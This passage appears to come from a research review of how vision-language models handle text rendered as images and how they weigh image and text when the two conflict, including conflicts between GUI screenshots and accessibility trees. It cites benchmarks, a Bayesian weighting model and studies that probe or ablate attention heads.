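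Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They collected the model's own correct solutions to text problems, paired each with an image of the problem, and trained the model to produce that solution from the image. Training on about 7,000 examples for two hours on one graphics processor raised Qwen3-VL-8B's image score on GSM8K from 30.7% to 92.7%, compared with 94.1% for text. The vision encoder stayed frozen, so its output must already have contained the words and numbers, and training changed how the language model used them.

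But the results depend on the prompts. Sun and colleagues told models to put only the final answer between two tags and did not ask for any working, so each model decided whether to reason, and small changes in format could affect that decision. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.9% on GSM8K when the instruction was part of the image, and 4.5% when the instruction came as text beside an image of the problem. The problem was an image in both cases, with nearly all the same pixels, so the use of an image alone does not explain the drop.

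Most agents write some reasoning before each action, because their harness prompts them to or their training rewards it. Their output is therefore less likely to shrink to 32 characters than in this test, though it could in a harness that requires a command with no reasoning.

### Do models struggle with the way evaluators draw text?

Another possibility is that models do worse on these images because a few lines of black type on a blank background look unlike most of the scanned documents and web pages they were trained on.

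*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared text and image versions of 1,500 questions on more than 30 models. In 1,000 of these, the question accompanies a photograph or diagram, and only the form of the question changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.6 points lower when the question was shown as an image, and GPT-5.2 scored 11.7 points lower. Larger models did not always lose less. InternVL3.5, with 241 billion parameters, lost 13.7 points, while MiMo-VL-7B-RL, with 7 billion, lost 0.3.

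Rendering explained most of the gap between text and image input for one strong model, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. It scored 3.1 points lower on images overall, 7.7 lower with 9-point type and 9.2 lower with a brush-style handwriting font. With larger type or ordinary fonts the gap almost vanished, and in some settings the model scored slightly higher on images. This suggests that image input does not in itself prevent a model from using text well. Good rendering may not close the gap for every model, though. In a preliminary experiment, Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B still did worse on images at the best type size.

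Sun and colleagues also found that the font could change accuracy by up to 47 points, with handwriting lowering it most, whereas most models in REST+ stayed within 2 points across fonts. The particular fonts and prompts are more likely reasons for the disagreement than the one Sun and colleagues suggest, which is that REST measures consistency while they measured accuracy. Their explanation can't be right because the font comparison in REST+ also measured accuracy.

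Results on real documents were mixed. On questions about scientific papers, all five models that Sun and colleagues tested did better with images of the pages than with the extracted text, and GPT-5.2 rose from 51.9% with text to 77.3% with images. On questions about Wikipedia passages, which are closer to what a browser agent sees, five of six models did worse with a screenshot, and GPT-5.2 fell from 97.5% to 71.7%. The Wikipedia set has only 100 questions, and the live pages had changed since its passages were collected, so the text and screenshots did not match exactly. Even so, the Wikipedia results give little support to the idea that the gap disappears once the images look natural.

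If poor reading is the problem, a better reader should fix it. Liu and colleagues used PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, a specialised text-recognition model, to transcribe their images, and gave the transcripts to two vision-language models:

| Model | Original text | Image | PaddleOCR transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.1% | 52.3% | 56.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.3% | 50.2% | 56.9% |

The transcripts recovered a little over half of the loss for one model and nearly three quarters for the other. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the main weakness is in perception. However, the transcript comes from a better reader and also reaches the model as text, and either difference could have produced the improvement.

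### Do models read correctly and then fail to use it?

To separate reading from use, the model has to work from its own transcript. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, did this with MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They measured accuracy on the original text, on the image, and on the transcript that the model itself made from the image. The modality gap then splits into two parts:

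$$A_{\text{text}} - A_{\text{image}} = (A_{\text{text}} - A_{\text{transcript}}) + (A_{\text{transcript}} - A_{\text{image}})$$

The gap between text and image accuracy has two parts. The first is the accuracy lost to misreading the image. The second is the accuracy lost by working from the image instead of the model's own transcript of it. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 75.53% from text, 70.87% from images and 76.40% from its transcripts. Its gap of 4.66 points is therefore −0.87 from misreading plus 5.53 from working from the image, so misreading caused no measurable loss. Qwen2.5-VL-3B showed the same pattern with a gap of 10.9 points.

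When Lau and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote about as much for images (985 tokens) as for text (949). The gap between its text and image scores was under 5 points, compared with 63 in the tests by Sun and colleagues, where its answers shrank to 32 characters. The two tests used different problems, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that short answers explain the very large gaps and that something else explains the smaller gap that remains.

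Lau and colleagues give more prominence to the finding that 92.36% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers on images came after a correct transcription. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model transcribed 484 of the 500 problems correctly, so almost any error would follow a correct transcription. The gap between text and images is about 22 errors, since the model got about 122 problems wrong from text and 144 from images. Eleven of the 144 came after a misreading, so misreading could explain at most half of the gap, and the transcript test suggests that it explains less.

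Newer models still have a gap, and it costs them more points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, than on MATH-500:

| Model | MATH-500, text | MATH-500, image | GPQA Diamond, text | GPQA Diamond, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.7% | 94.0% | 76.1% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.0% | 94.2% | 73.9% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.9% | 93.8% | 82.0% | 77.8% |

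The average loss was 2.5 points on MATH-500 and 7.5 on GPQA Diamond, but this difference doesn't establish that images interfere more with harder reasoning. The models had little room to fall on MATH-500, and their errors increased proportionally more there. Gemma 4's error rate rose by about 80% on MATH-500, from 3.3% to 6.0%, and by about 40% on GPQA Diamond, from 23.9% to 34.0%. The GPQA Diamond questions also contain chemical names and formulas that are easy to misread.

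Lau and colleagues developed TIGER, a training method that collects problems a model solved from text but failed from an image, and rewards the model for solving the image version. TIGER raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on MATH-500 images from 70.9% to 82.4%. Training on the same problems as text raised the image score to 79.3%, so roughly three quarters of the improvement came from practice at mathematics and the rest from practising on images. TIGER also improved scores on geometry diagrams and charts that were not in the training data. Neither this study nor the one by Sun and colleagues tested its trained models as agents.

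Each of the three explanations probably accounts for part of the gap. Losses of tens of points mostly occur when a model answers without writing out its reasoning, or when it has had little training on images of text. Small or unusual type can lower scores by several more points. A capable model that reads the image correctly and reasons at full length still loses a few points on most questions. This remaining gap is the best evidence so far that models can read words in an image correctly and still use them less well than the same words given as text.

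### Evidence from inside the models

In a model with a large representation gap, the vectors for a word and for a picture of the same thing point in quite different directions. Van Sprang and colleagues measured this gap in the open models from REST, using 1,000 photographs and their labels. They averaged the vectors of each photograph's tokens into one vector $\mathbf{u}$ and those of each label into another, $\mathbf{v}$, and compared directions by cosine similarity:

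$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

A model's similarity score was the share of photographs whose most similar label was the correct one, measured at the layer where this share was highest. The score was also calculated using pictures of the written label instead of photographs. Models with higher scores tended to have higher RER on REST.

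This correlation across about a dozen models fits the idea that models give different answers because they represent text and images differently. But better training could easily improve both numbers without one causing the other, and Van Sprang and colleagues leave the question of cause open.

Lau and colleagues took the vectors that the TIGER-trained Qwen3-VL-8B produced for an image and substituted them into the original model before it answered. Accuracy on MATH-500 images rose from 70.9% to 75.2%, so how the image is encoded affects how well the model reasons. They also estimated which directions in the model's vectors become active when it reasons step by step about text. Image inputs activated these directions modestly more after training, rising from 0.315 to 0.377 on a scale from 0 to 1.

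Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, show why correlations of this kind should be interpreted cautiously. They gave three omni models, which accept sound as well as text and images, the same multiple-choice questions with the evidence as either audio or an image, so their results apply only indirectly to text. They found two sets of directions in the models' vectors at the point where the model answers. The first, a three-dimensional answer subspace, can be used to tell which of the options A to D the model is about to choose. The second has two dimensions and helps predict whether the model's audio and image answers will differ.

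They then pushed the vectors along each set of directions. Large pushes in the answer subspace changed 83% to 100% of answers. Pushes along the directions that predict disagreement had no more effect than pushes in random directions. When the two inputs had originally produced the same answer, a push in the answer subspace applied to only one of them made the answers differ in 77% to 100% of cases, compared with 5% to 25% when both got the same push.

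Some of this is nearly true by construction, since a subspace chosen because it encodes the answer should affect the answer. The finding about the other directions is more useful because it shows that a pattern inside a model can predict disagreement without causing it. The same may hold for the similarity scores that go with REST. Cho and Park found that removing the average difference between audio and image vectors hardly affected how well they could predict disagreement. If the same is true of text and images, shifting all image vectors closer to the text vectors may not make a model much more consistent.

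### What pictures of text leave out

A paired test needs the same content as text and as an image, but most of a screen has no equivalent text version. For example, whoever writes "Archive is 80% full" to describe a storage bar in the mail program's settings window has already measured the bar. If a model did better with the sentence, the reason could be that someone else had done the perception. The same is true of icons, greyed-out buttons and the position of a switch next to a name. REST and similar tests are therefore informative about how models handle labels, messages and documents on a screen, but much less so about how they handle other elements.

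A few studies test images that show more than printed words. Van Sprang and colleagues also found inconsistency with chess positions, for which a board diagram and written notation can convey the same information. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaces words in a question with pictures of what they name. Accuracy fell by 4.2% for the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, and by up to 47.4% for weaker ones, and the loss generally grew as more words were replaced. But a picture is more ambiguous than a word, so the two versions of each question match less exactly than those in REST.

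An agent's screenshot and accessibility tree each contain information that the other lacks. If an agent does better with the tree, the reason could be that text is easier to use or that the tree contains more of what the task requires. A modality gap measured with REST can't show which.

Finally, the text and the image in these tests always agree, so the tests can't show which one a model would follow if a label on the screen contradicted the text it had received. Being able to read both doesn't guarantee a sensible choice. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) reports that models with near-perfect transcription still treat conflicting evidence differently depending on whether it comes as text or as an image.

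## Controlled tests in which image and text disagree

An experimenter can test which source a model follows by pairing a picture that supports one answer with a passage that supports another. In one test, a street photograph shows a green traffic light, the caption describes all the lights as red, and the question asks for the light's colour. The experimenter also asks the question with the picture alone and with the caption alone. If the model answers "green" from the picture and "red" from the caption, its answer when given both shows which it followed.

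These tests measure whether a model favors the image or the text. The text is usually false, so papers tend to count following it as a mistake, but the model often has no way to tell from the input which source to distrust. Most of the tests also require a single answer, so they don't show whether the model would have pointed out the disagreement if it could.

### The claim of "blind faith in text"

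Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested ten models on 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages. GPT-4o wrote passages that supported either the right answer or a wrong one, and each prompt warned that the text might contain errors. The analysis kept only questions that a model answered differently from the picture alone and from the text alone. On these, the text preference ratio is

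$$\text{TPR} = \frac{p_{\text{txt}}}{p_{\text{txt}} + p_{\text{img}}}$$

where $p_{\text{txt}}$ is the share of combined inputs on which the model repeated its text-only answer, and $p_{\text{img}}$ the share on which it repeated its image-only answer. With false text, five of the models did as follows:

| Model | Photographs: accuracy without text | Photographs: accuracy with false text | TPR, photographs | TPR, documents | TPR, web pages |
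|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% | 87.8% | 59.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 82.7% | 47.7% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% | 37.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% | 18.0% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% | 3.2% | 1.0% |

Deng and colleagues called the pattern "blind faith in text". The phrase fits LLaVA-NeXT-7B but not Claude Sonnet, which lost no accuracy on photographs and nearly always followed the image on documents. The ratio can understate the harm from false text because it excludes answers that match neither source. Qwen2-VL-7B's ratio on photographs was only 29%, yet its accuracy fell 35 points when the text was false.

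The web-page questions are the closest to an agent's work. The model had to name a site's brand from a screenshot and the page's HTML, where a phishing site can insert a false name. The false name almost never misled GPT-4o, but it reduced Molmo-7B's accuracy from 87% to 41%.

Telling a model which source to use made little difference. Qwen2-VL-7B's average ratio was 16.8% with an instruction to focus on the text and 14.2% with an instruction to focus on the image. Fine-tuning worked much better. After training on 1,000 examples, LLaVA-NeXT-7B scored 71.3% on photographs with false text, up from 28.7%, though its score fell by about 5 points when the text was correct.

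### Models that favour the image

Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, found the opposite tendency in some models. They gave photographs wrong captions, such as "A photo of a cat" for a photo of a dog. They then asked either what the image showed or what the caption said, so an answer taken from the other source was wrong.

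InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when asked about the caption than about the image, and often reported what the image showed instead. On Pascal VOC, a set of ordinary photographs, Qwen2.5-VL scored 91.7% on questions about the image and 86.0% on questions about the caption. On CIFAR-100, it scored 98.4% for captions but only 31.4% for images. CIFAR-100 images are 32 pixels square, so poor visual detail plausibly explains the low image score.

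*Grounding on Request* (2026) also found that whether models favoured the text or the image depended on the test. All three models it tested favoured text on one set of conflicts, but both Qwen models favoured the image on two others, which a general bias towards text can't explain.

### A rule for weighing two sources

Psychologists had a similar debate about the human senses. They first described one sense as dominating another, then found that people rely less on sight when it is blurred. A Bayesian observer, an idealised reasoner who weighs each source by how strongly it supports each answer, would do the same. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) tests whether this idea also predicts how models behave.

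The experiment used 2,765 conflicts between image and text, based on documents, photographs and real-world scenes. It weakened the text by replacing 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the passage's words with random words from other passages, and the image by applying Gaussian blur of 0, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels. Combining the six levels of each gives 36 versions of every conflict.

For a question $q$, a text $t$ and an image $v$, let $a_T$ be the answer that the text supports and $a_V$ the answer that the image supports. The model's preference is

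$$s_J = \log P(a_T \mid q, t, v) - \log P(a_V \mid q, t, v)$$

which is positive when the model favours the text's answer. Barua and colleagues measured the same log-odds with the question alone ($\pi_0$, the prior), with the question and text ($s_T$), and with the question and image ($s_V$). Subtracting the prior leaves the evidence that each source adds:

$$e_T = s_T - \pi_0, \qquad e_V = s_V - \pi_0$$

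Bayes' rule then gives a prediction for the two sources together. If the text and image are independent evidence once the answer is fixed, then $P(t, v \mid a) = P(t \mid a)\,P(v \mid a)$. Multiplying probabilities means adding their logarithms, so a calibrated observer would have $s_J = e_T + e_V + \pi_0$. Each source would move the combined answer exactly as far as it moves the answer alone. The biased version gives each source a weight:

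$$s_J = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

A ratio $\beta_T/\beta_V$ above 1 indicates a bias towards text. The reliability of an input affects its evidence term. For example, blurring the image moves $e_V$ closer to zero, so the image has less influence even though its weight $\beta_V$ stays the same.

### The answer switches as the text degrades

Take the traffic light, and suppose that the evidence is average for Qwen3.5-4B on clean real-world scenes. The caption alone adds $e_T = 4.768$, which is odds of about 118 to 1 for "red". The photograph alone adds $e_V = -1.653$, or about 5 to 1 for "green". The prior is $-0.102$, and the fitted weights are 0.477 for text and 0.707 for images. Then

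$$s_J = 0.477 \times 4.768 - 0.707 \times 1.653 - 0.102 \approx 1.00$$

and the probability of "red" is $1/(1 + e^{-1.00})$, about 73%. The model follows the text although it gives the image the larger weight.

Garbling the caption lowers $e_T$. The lower values in this table are illustrative:

| Text evidence $e_T$ | $s_J$ | Probability of "red" | Same, with both weights at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
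| 4.768 (clean caption) | 1.00 | 73% | 95% |
| 3.5 | 0.40 | 60% | 85% |
| 2.0 | −0.32 | 42% | 56% |
| 0 (no information) | −1.27 | 22% | 15% |

The model's answer changes from "red" to "green" once $e_T$ falls below about 2.66. A calibrated observer with the same evidence would keep answering "red" until $e_T$ fell to about 1.76, so by this standard the model gives the text too little weight.

### How well the rule fits

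Barua and colleagues fitted the weights separately for each model and dataset, using only versions in which at most one source was degraded. They then predicted preferences on new examples with both sources degraded. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in $s_J$ that a rule accounts for, for the biased rule and two simpler ones:

| Model | Follow the more confident source | Both weights at 1 | Fitted weights |
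|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The models seem to blend the two sources, since a rule that picks the more confident one predicts much worse. Letting the effect of the text depend on the strength of the image evidence improved $R^2$ by at most 0.001. When Barua and colleagues damaged the inputs in other ways, by blacking out pixels and rewriting passages to be vaguer, the old weights predicted almost as well as newly fitted ones. For three larger models, with up to 12 billion parameters, $R^2$ was between 0.76 and 0.87.

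On clean inputs, text evidence was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as image evidence, partly because in this test the passage states the answer while the model has to work it out from the picture. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash weighted images more heavily than text on every dataset, with bias ratios from 0.56 to 0.68, but could still follow the text. Much of the "blind faith" in text seen in earlier tests may therefore come from passages that were easier to use than the pictures.

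The smaller biases are less certain. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B on real-world scenes, the ratio was 1.44 when fitted to individual examples and 1.09 when fitted to averages. Noise in the evidence measurements could explain such a difference, because it tends to shrink fitted weights and may shrink one more than the other.

The preference scores also come from the probabilities of two fixed answers, measured before any reasoning. When the models reasoned first and then chose between two options, their choice matched the sign of $s_J$ in 75% to 82% of the cases where swapping the options did not change the choice. An agent that reasons before it acts could therefore depart from the rule fairly often.

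### Degrading each source for the same item

Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, tested whether a model reacts equally to damage to the image and damage to the text. They degraded one source and kept the other clean, using four levels of legibility from clean to heavily degraded. They made images increasingly blurry and noisy, and gave each character in the text an 8%, 18% or 35% chance of being deleted or replaced.

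Their tests come in two forms. In the arithmetic tests, the image shows one word problem and the text contains a different one. In the chart test, a chart and a written report support different answers to the same question, with 229 such conflicts. Ghosh and colleagues measured how far the log-odds moved towards the clean source between the cleanest and most degraded levels:

| Model | GSM8K arithmetic: text degraded | GSM8K arithmetic: image degraded | Charts: report degraded | Charts: chart degraded |
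|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics3-8B | 4.84 | 0.75 | 4.48 | 7.38 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.98 | 0.02 | 1.51 | 2.75 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.01 | 0.86 | 1.78 | 3.24 |

On arithmetic, five of six open models reacted more strongly to damaged text than to a damaged image. On charts, all six reacted more strongly to a damaged image, even when a picture of a table replaced the chart. Judged by their written answers, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash also reacted more strongly to damaged images on charts, and GPT-5.6-Luna reacted more strongly to damaged text on arithmetic.

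The arithmetic pairs are weak evidence about belief, because two different problems can both have correct answers and the model is choosing which one to solve. The chart test is more relevant to how models combine sources, because its sources contradict each other about one fact.

Both studies find that models rely more on whichever source is clearer, and that they don't always favour text or always favour images. Their findings on whether a model's weighting is stable are compatible, because Barua and colleagues fitted new weights for every dataset and so showed stability across kinds of damage, not across tasks.

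Their rule can also produce a reversal when the bias ratio stays almost the same. Losing all the text evidence moves the preference by $\beta_T|e_T|$, and losing all the image evidence moves it by $\beta_V|e_V|$. For Qwen3.5-4B with average evidence, the text and image shifts are 2.27 and 1.17 on real-world scenes, but 2.36 and 2.48 on documents. The bias ratio is about 0.67 in both cases, and the reversal comes mainly from stronger image evidence on documents.

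Ghosh and colleagues tried to rule out this kind of explanation by adjusting for the accuracy a model lost when it had only the degraded source, and the reversal remained. But accuracy is a coarse measure of evidence, because a model can go from nearly certain to barely confident and still answer correctly. Measuring $e_T$ and $e_V$ on the same items would be a better test.

### What probes find inside a model

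When a model follows one source, it may have lost the information in the other or kept it without using it. Hua and colleagues investigated this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict something, such as the object in the picture, from a model's internal vectors. On Pascal VOC, probes recovered both the image's label and the caption's label with high accuracy after the early layers, whichever source the question asked about. Another probe distinguished matching image-caption pairs from mismatched ones almost perfectly in the final layers.

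This makes it unlikely that the models failed because they had not encoded one of the sources. It doesn't show that they detected the conflict in any useful sense, because a successful probe means only that a simple classifier can extract the information, which the model itself may never use.

Hua and colleagues also sorted the vectors into clusters and checked whether these matched the image labels or the caption labels better. The difference between the two matches correlated at 0.94 with how accurately a model reported the requested source. But the vectors came from the last layer, where they should partly reflect the answer the model is about to give, so the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

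Researchers can test cause more directly by changing a component of the model and observing how the output changes. They usually change attention heads, small units that move information between tokens. Hua and colleagues multiplied the output of individual heads in Qwen2.5-VL by ten. Amplifying one head made the model better at reporting whichever source the question named, raising accuracy on Pascal VOC from 91.7% to 95.2% for images and from 86.0% to 92.3% for captions. Amplifying another made the model favour images regardless of the question, which raised accuracy for images to 96.3% and cut accuracy for captions to 55.0%.

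### Prompt-induced hallucination

A false premise in the user's request can also conflict with an image. Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, asked three 7-billion-parameter models to count the objects in pictures and kept the pictures for which the models counted correctly. They then asked the models to describe more objects than a picture showed, for example with "Describe the four waterlilies" for a picture of three.

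With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number but accepted the false one in roughly 20% to 40% of cases. With more than four, they accepted it in up to 80% or 90% of cases. One model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. The models also gave the correct count a lower probability when there were more objects, which is consistent with text having more influence when visual evidence is weak. The correlation between confidence and following the prompt was moderate in two models (0.37 and 0.46) but only 0.10 in LLaVA-OneVision.

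To find the components responsible, Rudman and colleagues used ablation, which means disabling part of a model and observing what changes. They replaced each head's output with its average, which removes what the head contributes for a particular input, and ranked heads by how often this restored the true count. They then disabled the top three heads in Qwen2-VL and the top ten in each of the other models:

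| Model | False number repeated: before | After random heads | After selected heads | True number given: before | After selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.6% | 37.8% | 1.4% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.5% | 54.6% | 3.2% | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.1% | 58.3% | 10.2% | 30.5% | 70.9% |

Accuracy on ordinary counting hardly fell, and scores on two general image tests changed by less than 2 points. The researchers chose the heads for their effect on counting, so success on counting is partly expected, and a test with false colours is more convincing. Disabling the same heads reduced acceptance of the false colour from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro.

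Many of the heads were in the earliest layers. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, which are built on the same language model, shared half of their top ten heads. This suggests that the copying comes mostly from the language model, not from the parts that process images.

An ablation can show that a component contributes to a behaviour under the tested conditions, but not that it has no other role, because disabling it also changes the input to every later layer. In Qwen2-VL, the ablated model gave more correct answers but copied the prompt's format more often, while in Janus-Pro it copied the format less, so the same kind of ablation seems to have different effects in different models.

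Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, identified influential attention heads in a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, by copying head outputs from image-only and text-only runs into runs where image and text conflicted. They then shifted the attention of 30 of the model's more than 1,000 heads towards the image. This raised the share of conflicts in which the model gave the image's answer from 47.3% to 79.5%. Shifting 30 random heads left the rate at 47.5%, and instructing the model to follow the image raised it only to 61.1%. So the model could have used the image in many of the conflicts where it followed the text.

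### When following the text is an error

Following the text can be rational when the text is clear and the image is hard to make out. In Pan and colleagues' blur test, Qwen3-VL-8B seems at first to rely on the text more than the blur justifies. With heavy blur, it still answered 65.1% of questions correctly from the image alone, but it followed the image in only 3.2% of cases where image and text conflicted.

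Yet a rational observer follows whichever source is more likely to be right in each disagreement, rather than dividing its choices in proportion to reliability. Suppose that text is right 90% of the time and a reading of a blurred picture 65% of the time, with independent errors. The observer should then follow the text every time, unless it can tell that a particular picture is clearer than most. A rate of 3.2% could therefore result from sensible weighing.

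The weak point in this defence is its assumption that the text is right 90% of the time. The evidence term $e_T$ measures how strongly a passage supports an answer, so a fluent false caption can score as high as a true one. Random words lower $e_T$ because they make the passage harder to use, but an outdated or deliberately false passage doesn't have this problem. At best, the Bayesian rule shows that a model combines its own readings consistently, and even that is only partly true, because the calibrated version fits much worse than the version with biased weights.

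A model is clearly wrong to follow the text when the question asks what the image shows, as in half of Hua and colleagues' tests. It is also wrong to do so when the screenshot is readable and the model has good reason to distrust the text, such as HTML that a phishing site controls. An agent can face similar choices when a screenshot and the page's structure disagree.

Prompt-induced hallucination is an error for another reason. A model that is unsure whether a picture contains nine or ten cats has some grounds for accepting a prompt that says ten, but that uncertainty gives it no reason to accept fifty-nine. A user who mentions fifty-nine cats may be mistaken, and a useful answer would correct the number.

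When a model has no reason to trust one source over the other, it may be sensible to withhold judgement and look for more evidence. An agent can do this by zooming in, reloading the page or asking the user, but the models in these tests had to answer from the inputs they were given.

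## Interface tests in which the screenshot, the structure and the instruction disagree

Many agents receive both a screenshot and the structure of the same screen, so image and text can conflict at any step of ordinary work. CLAY, a set of Android screens that people annotated, gives an idea of how often. In it, 10.6% of the entries in the structure have no valid counterpart on the screen, and 37.4% of screens have at least one such entry. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, tested which source models follow when the two disagree. (GUI stands for graphical user interface.)

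These tests hold the task fixed and change one input, so they can show that the input caused a change in the answer. They don't measure how often conflicts disrupt real tasks, and most of them end after one answer or one click.

### Changing one channel at a time

In one test item, or probe, the screenshot shows a web page with a highlighted control that reads "Reservations". The researchers edited the page's structure so that the same control reads "Budget Truck", and asked the model for the control's text. They ran each probe under several conditions:

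- **Agreement:** the screenshot and the structure both contain the true value.
- **Structure swap:** the screenshot stays the same and the structure contains a false value.
- **Pixels only:** the model gets the screenshot without the structure, which measures perception.
- **Structure only:** the model gets the structure without the screenshot.
- **Pixel swap:** the structure stays true and the researchers edit the picture. As a control, they also redraw the true value in the picture, to check that editing alone doesn't change the answer.
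- **No evidence:** the researchers cover the control and remove the structure, which exposes the model's guess.

The model picks from a fixed set of options, and a program compares its choice with the true and false values. The true value is always the one on the screen. The 735 probes come from six groups:

| Group | Probes | How the structure differs from the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 120 | Edited to contain other text from the same page |
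| Live websites | 225 | Unedited differences from 38 sites |
| Possible ghost controls on mobile | 250 | Unedited entries for elements that may not be on the screen |
| Mobile widgets | 50 | Edited to call an icon, image or switch a text label |
| Desktop graphics | 60 | Edited to give an icon or text label the opposite type |
| Visible mobile controls | 30 | No difference, as a check on perception |

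The main measure is the Perception-Fusion Gap (PFG). It considers only the probes that a model answers correctly from pixels alone, and gives the share of these on which it adopts the false value once the structure is there too:

$$\text{PFG} = \frac{|\{i : \hat{y}_i^{\text{pix}} = a_i \text{ and } \hat{y}_i^{\text{swap}} = b_i\}|}{|\{i : \hat{y}_i^{\text{pix}} = a_i\}|}$$

Here $a_i$ is the value on the screen, $b_i$ the false value in the structure, and $\hat{y}_i$ the model's answer under each condition. Qwen3-VL-30B read about 102 of the 120 web probes correctly from pixels. It then followed the false structure on about 72 of those, so its PFG is 72/102, or about 0.71. PFG excludes the other 18 or so probes because the model may have misread the screen.

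### Which source the models followed

All seven models could read the screen, and all seven often gave the structure's answer anyway:

| Model | Correct from pixels alone | Followed the false structure | PFG |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| gpt-4o | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
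| InternVL3-8B | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

A model could pass the pixels-only check by guessing from the rest of the page. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the check on the four open models with a tight crop of the control. The PFG changed by at most 0.06, so guessing from context doesn't explain the PFG.

The results depend heavily on the prompt, however. When the screenshot came before the structure, gpt-5.4 followed the false value on 24% of web probes instead of 55%. When the prompt named the screenshot as the authoritative source, the rate fell to 10% and the PFG fell from 0.51 to 0.05. Much of this model's gap therefore comes from ambiguity about which source is authoritative, which a harness can resolve in the prompt.

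The same point affects the comparison with people. Two annotators who saw both the screenshot and the structure chose the false value only 3% of the time across 120 probes from the three edited groups. But they were asked to pick the value on the screen and could answer "cannot tell", while the models had a neutral prompt and no such option. On web text alone, the annotators followed the structure 5% of the time. It is fairer to compare this with gpt-5.4's 10% with the cue, which leaves a much smaller difference.

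### Stale values and ghost controls

The live websites test whether unedited pages cause the same errors. A crawler saved each page's code, waited, and then took the screenshot, so some tickers, clocks and counters had changed in between. It also collected controls whose hidden description, in an "aria-label" or "title" attribute, differed from the visible text.

After the label check, 42 stale values from 11 sites remained. Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the outdated structure on 38% of them, OS-Atlas-7B on 45%, Qwen3-VL-30B on 76% and InternVL3-8B on 88%. None of the four followed a differing description more than 8% of the time. A description usually adds information about a control, whereas a stale value is a plausible answer to the question the model has to answer.

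A model can't tell from these inputs which one is older. If the crawler had taken the screenshot first, the structure would have contained the newer value and trusting the screenshot would have been the mistake. The error therefore comes partly from the harness, and capturing both together or adding timestamps could help. Even then, as *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) points out, a live page can change while the model is deciding what to do.

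Ghost controls are elements that the structure lists but the screen doesn't show. Two people checked the 250 candidates and agreed that 114 were really absent. The models had to judge whether each element was visible:

| Model | Noticed the absence from pixels alone | Called the ghost visible when given both inputs | Same, only where it had noticed the absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
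| InternVL3-8B | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

Qwen3-VL-30B was almost never misled by ghosts but followed stale text three times out of four, so a model's reliance on structure seems to vary with the type of conflict. Zhang and colleagues infer that the problem will not go away on its own in the next generation of models, but they tested only four open models, with 7 to 30 billion parameters, which is too few to support that forecast.

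### The exception for icons and widgets

When the structure listed a mobile widget as a text label but the screenshot showed an icon, image or switch, five of the seven models went by the screenshot on 80% to 98% of probes. The exceptions were gpt-5.4-nano (42%) and OS-Atlas-7B (40%).

The desktop results are more mixed. Gpt-5.4 followed the screenshot on 68% of desktop probes, InternVL3-8B on 20% and OS-Atlas-7B on 2%. Some of these probes are ambiguous because a toolbar button can have both an icon and a text label. On the 46 probes that both annotators confirmed, gpt-5.4 followed the structure only 13% of the time, down from 32% on the full set, but InternVL3-8B still followed it 74% of the time, down from 80%.

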